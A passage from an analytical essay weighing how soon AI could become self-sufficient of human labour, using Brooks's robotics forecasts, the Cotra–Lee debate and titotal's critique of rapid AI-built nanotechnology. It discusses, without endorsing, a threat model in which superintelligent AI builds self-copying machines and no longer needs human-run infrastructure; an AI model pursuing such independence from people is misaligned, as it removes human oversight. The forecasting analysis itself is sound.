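| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed; by January 2025 Waymo offered something that looked like this |
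| A conversational agent with long-term memory in general use | 2025 | Too optimistic, in his judgement |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Too optimistic; both companies in the business had paused flights |

Brooks set about three dozen "no earlier than" dates and only ten deadlines. His correct forecasts show that he was right to resist the enthusiasm of 2018, but most are weak evidence of how long the technologies will take. He now thinks several of his earliest dates were much too early. For example, he had hoped that by now someone would have demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van through a front door.

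Whether the disputed prediction was wrong depends on the definition of "driverless". In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He doesn't count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. Yet he allowed services with remote staff when he settled the prediction about fifty cities. Under that looser standard, his 2032 prediction was too pessimistic by at least seven years.

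For self-sufficient AI, however, the strict standard is the right one, because the question is whether the machines could keep running without people. Waymo's cars still need them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. Brooks counts at least three people in every food robot delivery: one who loads the robot, one who unloads it, and a remote operator.

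Company executives have a much worse record than Brooks. He collected twenty forecasts they made around 2017 about self-driving cars. The dates for eighteen have passed, and by his reckoning none of those has come true, even late. He uses the list to illustrate hype, so it may not be a fair sample, and all eighteen concern one technology. They still suggest that people inside an industry can be badly wrong about when its product will work.

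Brooks has also been surprised by how quickly SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. The total grew by about 38% a year, which he calls a very high sustained rate for a complex technology. If annual robot production started at 10,000 and grew at that rate, it would reach only about 250,000 after a decade, while doubling every year would bring it to about 10 million. Rockets are a poor guide to mass-produced goods, but the comparison shows how ambitious a decade of doubling would be.

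In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, which contradicts Cotra's robot route. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because they are trying to teach robots to handle objects without a proper sense of touch. He also says that humanoid robots run for only minutes on a charge, cannot recharge themselves, and need a person's help to get up after a fall. One chief executive has nevertheless said that humanoid robots will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

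Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that leaders of several humanoid companies also considered their field overhyped. Some of Brooks's objections matter less for self-sufficiency than for business. For example, he thinks walking humanoids are too dangerous to be near people, which would slow their spread but not prevent them from working alone. Lee suggests that clumsy hands might be good enough if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

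One of Brooks's own examples also weakens Lee's worry about durability. An upper-body robot that Brooks's former company sold to a factory in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous use, when it shut down in 2025. The robot had no legs and worked around people who could maintain it, so the example shows only that a robot's arms and motors need not wear out within a week.

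### Could AI develop molecular manufacturing quickly?

Cotra's forecast includes a second route, in which highly capable AI systems develop tiny machines that copy themselves instead of relying on humanoid robots. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligent AI could do this quickly, using biological molecules to make its first tools and each generation of tools to make the next. The AI would then no longer need mines, chip factories or power plants run by humans.

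The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, examined the idea in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The article traces the work of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Merkle and Robert Freitas led from the early 2000s. The group planned to build objects from diamond-like material by placing carbon atoms with a sharp tip, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

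Researchers began with calculations. One paper simulated a tip placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tip containing germanium failed four times out of five, because the carbon tended to come away with the tip, and one containing silicon failed every time. A later simulation reported that the germanium tip worked reliably, though titotal doubts that result. The calculations also showed that two tips could stick together if they met.

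The collaboration had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team abandoned diamond after ten months because it couldn't get a clear enough image of the surface to tell whether it had placed anything there. Years of calculations about how to place carbon had not revealed this problem. The team then moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

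From this, titotal guesses that molecular manufacturing will take at least sixty more years at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. Such a long wait fits the record of missed dates for the technology. But to use that record against Yudkowsky's claim, one has to argue something like this:

1. People have wanted to build this technology for about forty years and have not succeeded.
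2. Therefore it is very hard for people to build.
3. AI would have to do the same physical research.
4. Therefore AI would also take a long time.

The first step is true, but it covers only one experimental team's ten months of work on diamond, which is too little to show how much research the whole problem needs. The failure makes it less likely that the problem was easy, but we can't infer from it whether finishing would take ten times as much work or ten thousand times as much.

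The argument that a problem will be hard for AI because it has been hard for people is even weaker. Biologists tried for decades to predict how proteins fold before AlphaFold largely solved the problem, so a forecast of AI progress based on theirs would have been far too pessimistic. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that people had determined by experiment. No similar collection exists for placing atoms mechanically, so an AI would have to obtain the data first.

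The third step is therefore the most important. In titotal's view, a program learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but experiments are far slower because someone has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out what went wrong last time. Theory can't replace this work, because exact quantum calculations are feasible only for small systems, and good approximate ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

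How much this matters depends on what share of the research time is physical. Suppose sixty years of work remain at today's pace, and AI does all the thinking a hundred times as fast. The time needed is then

60 × (thinking share ÷ 100 + physical share ÷ speed-up of physical work)

| Physical share of the time | Only the thinking gets faster | Physical work also gets five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
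| 50% | 30 years | 6 years |
| 20% | 12 years | 3 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 1 year |

If physical work takes up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking cannot reduce the wait below thirty years. AI could compress decades into a few years only if it also sped up the physical work, or if there was very little of it to begin with.

Laboratories could get results faster by running day and night and testing many samples at once, and a better researcher might need fewer experiments because it chose them well. Running experiments side by side doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last, and titotal points out that building a massive automated laboratory would be a large project. If such a laboratory needed general-purpose robots, the nanotechnology route would depend on progress on the robot route. In Cotra's version, people do some of the laboratory work, which reduces this problem.

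Readers objected that the article had avoided the real disagreement. To keep the analysis simple, titotal considered mainly the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself, but Yudkowsky expects that it will. One reader added that weeks or months of computing are not long for an AI that can wait. If each calculation takes two weeks and depends on the one before, an AI can do 26 a year. Whether that is slow depends on how many calculations it needs, which is unknown.

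The article's evidence about diamond is also narrower than the claim it is meant to test. Several readers suggested that an AI could redesign living cells instead. Cells already copy themselves using common materials, so the AI would not have to invent self-copying machinery, though it would still have to make the cells produce something that could run an AI. Another reader replied that when a favourite route runs into trouble, its supporters should become at least slightly less confident in their conclusion, even if they can name another route. That is reasonable, provided the first route was part of the reason for their confidence.

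Snodin's estimate implies at least a 30% chance that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, in which case no amount of speed would help. For assessing Yudkowsky's claim, the forty years without success are therefore most useful as evidence that the necessary experiments may be hard in ways that calculations don't reveal.

### Compressing decades into years

The argument about nanotechnology is an example of a broader claim that AI systems doing research would achieve in a few years what would take people decades. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that a year or two after superhuman AI agents begin inventing new technology, they will likely have developed things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

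Epoch AI divides this claim into two parts. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that AI systems will quickly become far better than human experts once they do all AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could then build almost anything within a couple of years. People have worked hard on the first part, but they have rarely tried to estimate how difficult particular technologies are, even though any researcher, human or not, would find a nuclear weapon much harder to make than an axe.

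The essay proposes that some researchers choose a technology, define it precisely, and estimate how long it would take to develop under explicit assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of the AI systems and the machines they control. They would not have to understand superintelligence to do this. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build molecular manufacturing within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level systems could not, whether the smarter ones could would depend on what additional abilities they had.

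Epoch AI could think of only one public example, which concerns energy. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and calculated that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its capacity within weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, capacity would grow about a thousandfold in seven months. This suggests that energy need not be the bottleneck, but Binder assumes the robot labour is available, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

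Epoch AI argues that it is possible to work out the engineering of a future technology in advance. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach space, and one did so 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples. Both men showed what was possible, but neither calculated when it would happen. Drexler's calculations for molecular machines also addressed possibility rather than timing. The last part of Epoch AI's proposal is to estimate how long development would take, so it is likely to be the least reliable.

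After researchers get a technology working, someone still has to produce it in quantity and persuade people to use it. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people often mistake the speed of one stage for the speed of another. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed more than fifty years of large-scale use.

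His main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he heard a talk about one that drove on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. By August 2026 Waymo had permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. If humanoid robots took as long, Lee's fifty years would look about right.

When a reader asked Brooks whether these periods are getting shorter, he answered that people always believe their own time is different and that there is no reason to think it is now. This dismisses the possibility too quickly, because at least some AI software now spreads in much less than his twenty years, as the rapid adoption of Claude Code showed. AI systems that could design products, plan factories and direct workers would also speed up some of the steps that made earlier technologies slow. His examples don't show by how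 much, because people did all the engineering in them.

Brooks's longest period, the fifty years it takes to reshape an economy, may also be the wrong comparison, because self-sufficient AI needs one complete supply chain that can run without people, which is a smaller task than automating everything people do. But that chain includes mines, power stations and the makers of thousands of components, so a large part of the economy would still have to change.

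### Evidence that would change their minds

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see in the next two or three years. Both would watch humanoid robots. If the number in use rose rapidly, even with mediocre hands, Lee would take it as a sign that he was wrong and that self-sufficient AI might be possible relatively soon. He would also watch their price and how easily people could repair them.

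Cotra would want to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories produce. She would also want to know whether a company with $100 million to spend could build a great hand now. If it could, hands are poor mainly because nobody has had a good enough reason to pay for better ones. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

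Cotra and Lee would react differently to a boom in specialized machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor. Cotra would count it as progress, since robots would be taking over more of the supply chain. Lee expects such a boom anyway. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone to carry the parts, unload the truck or mend the machine, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. He would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as evidence that people remain essential.

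Counting the people AI depends on would help decide between these views. If the number fell from tens of millions to thousands, Lee's claim about scattered tasks would be wrong. If it stopped falling while robots improved, the last 1% would be as hard to automate as he expects. The number also depends on what people allow. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed banning robots that can do physical jobs only humans can do now, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them.

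The nanotechnology route offers fewer early signs. A laboratory that could reliably place atoms on diamond and see the result would have overcome the obstacle that stopped Moriarty's team. Titotal's main argument would be weaker if automated laboratories shortened months of experiments to days, and stronger if AI systems produced many good designs but each one still took months to test. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability for this route, because it depends on what systems far more intelligent than people could discover. That uncertainty also makes it hard to justify a high probability.
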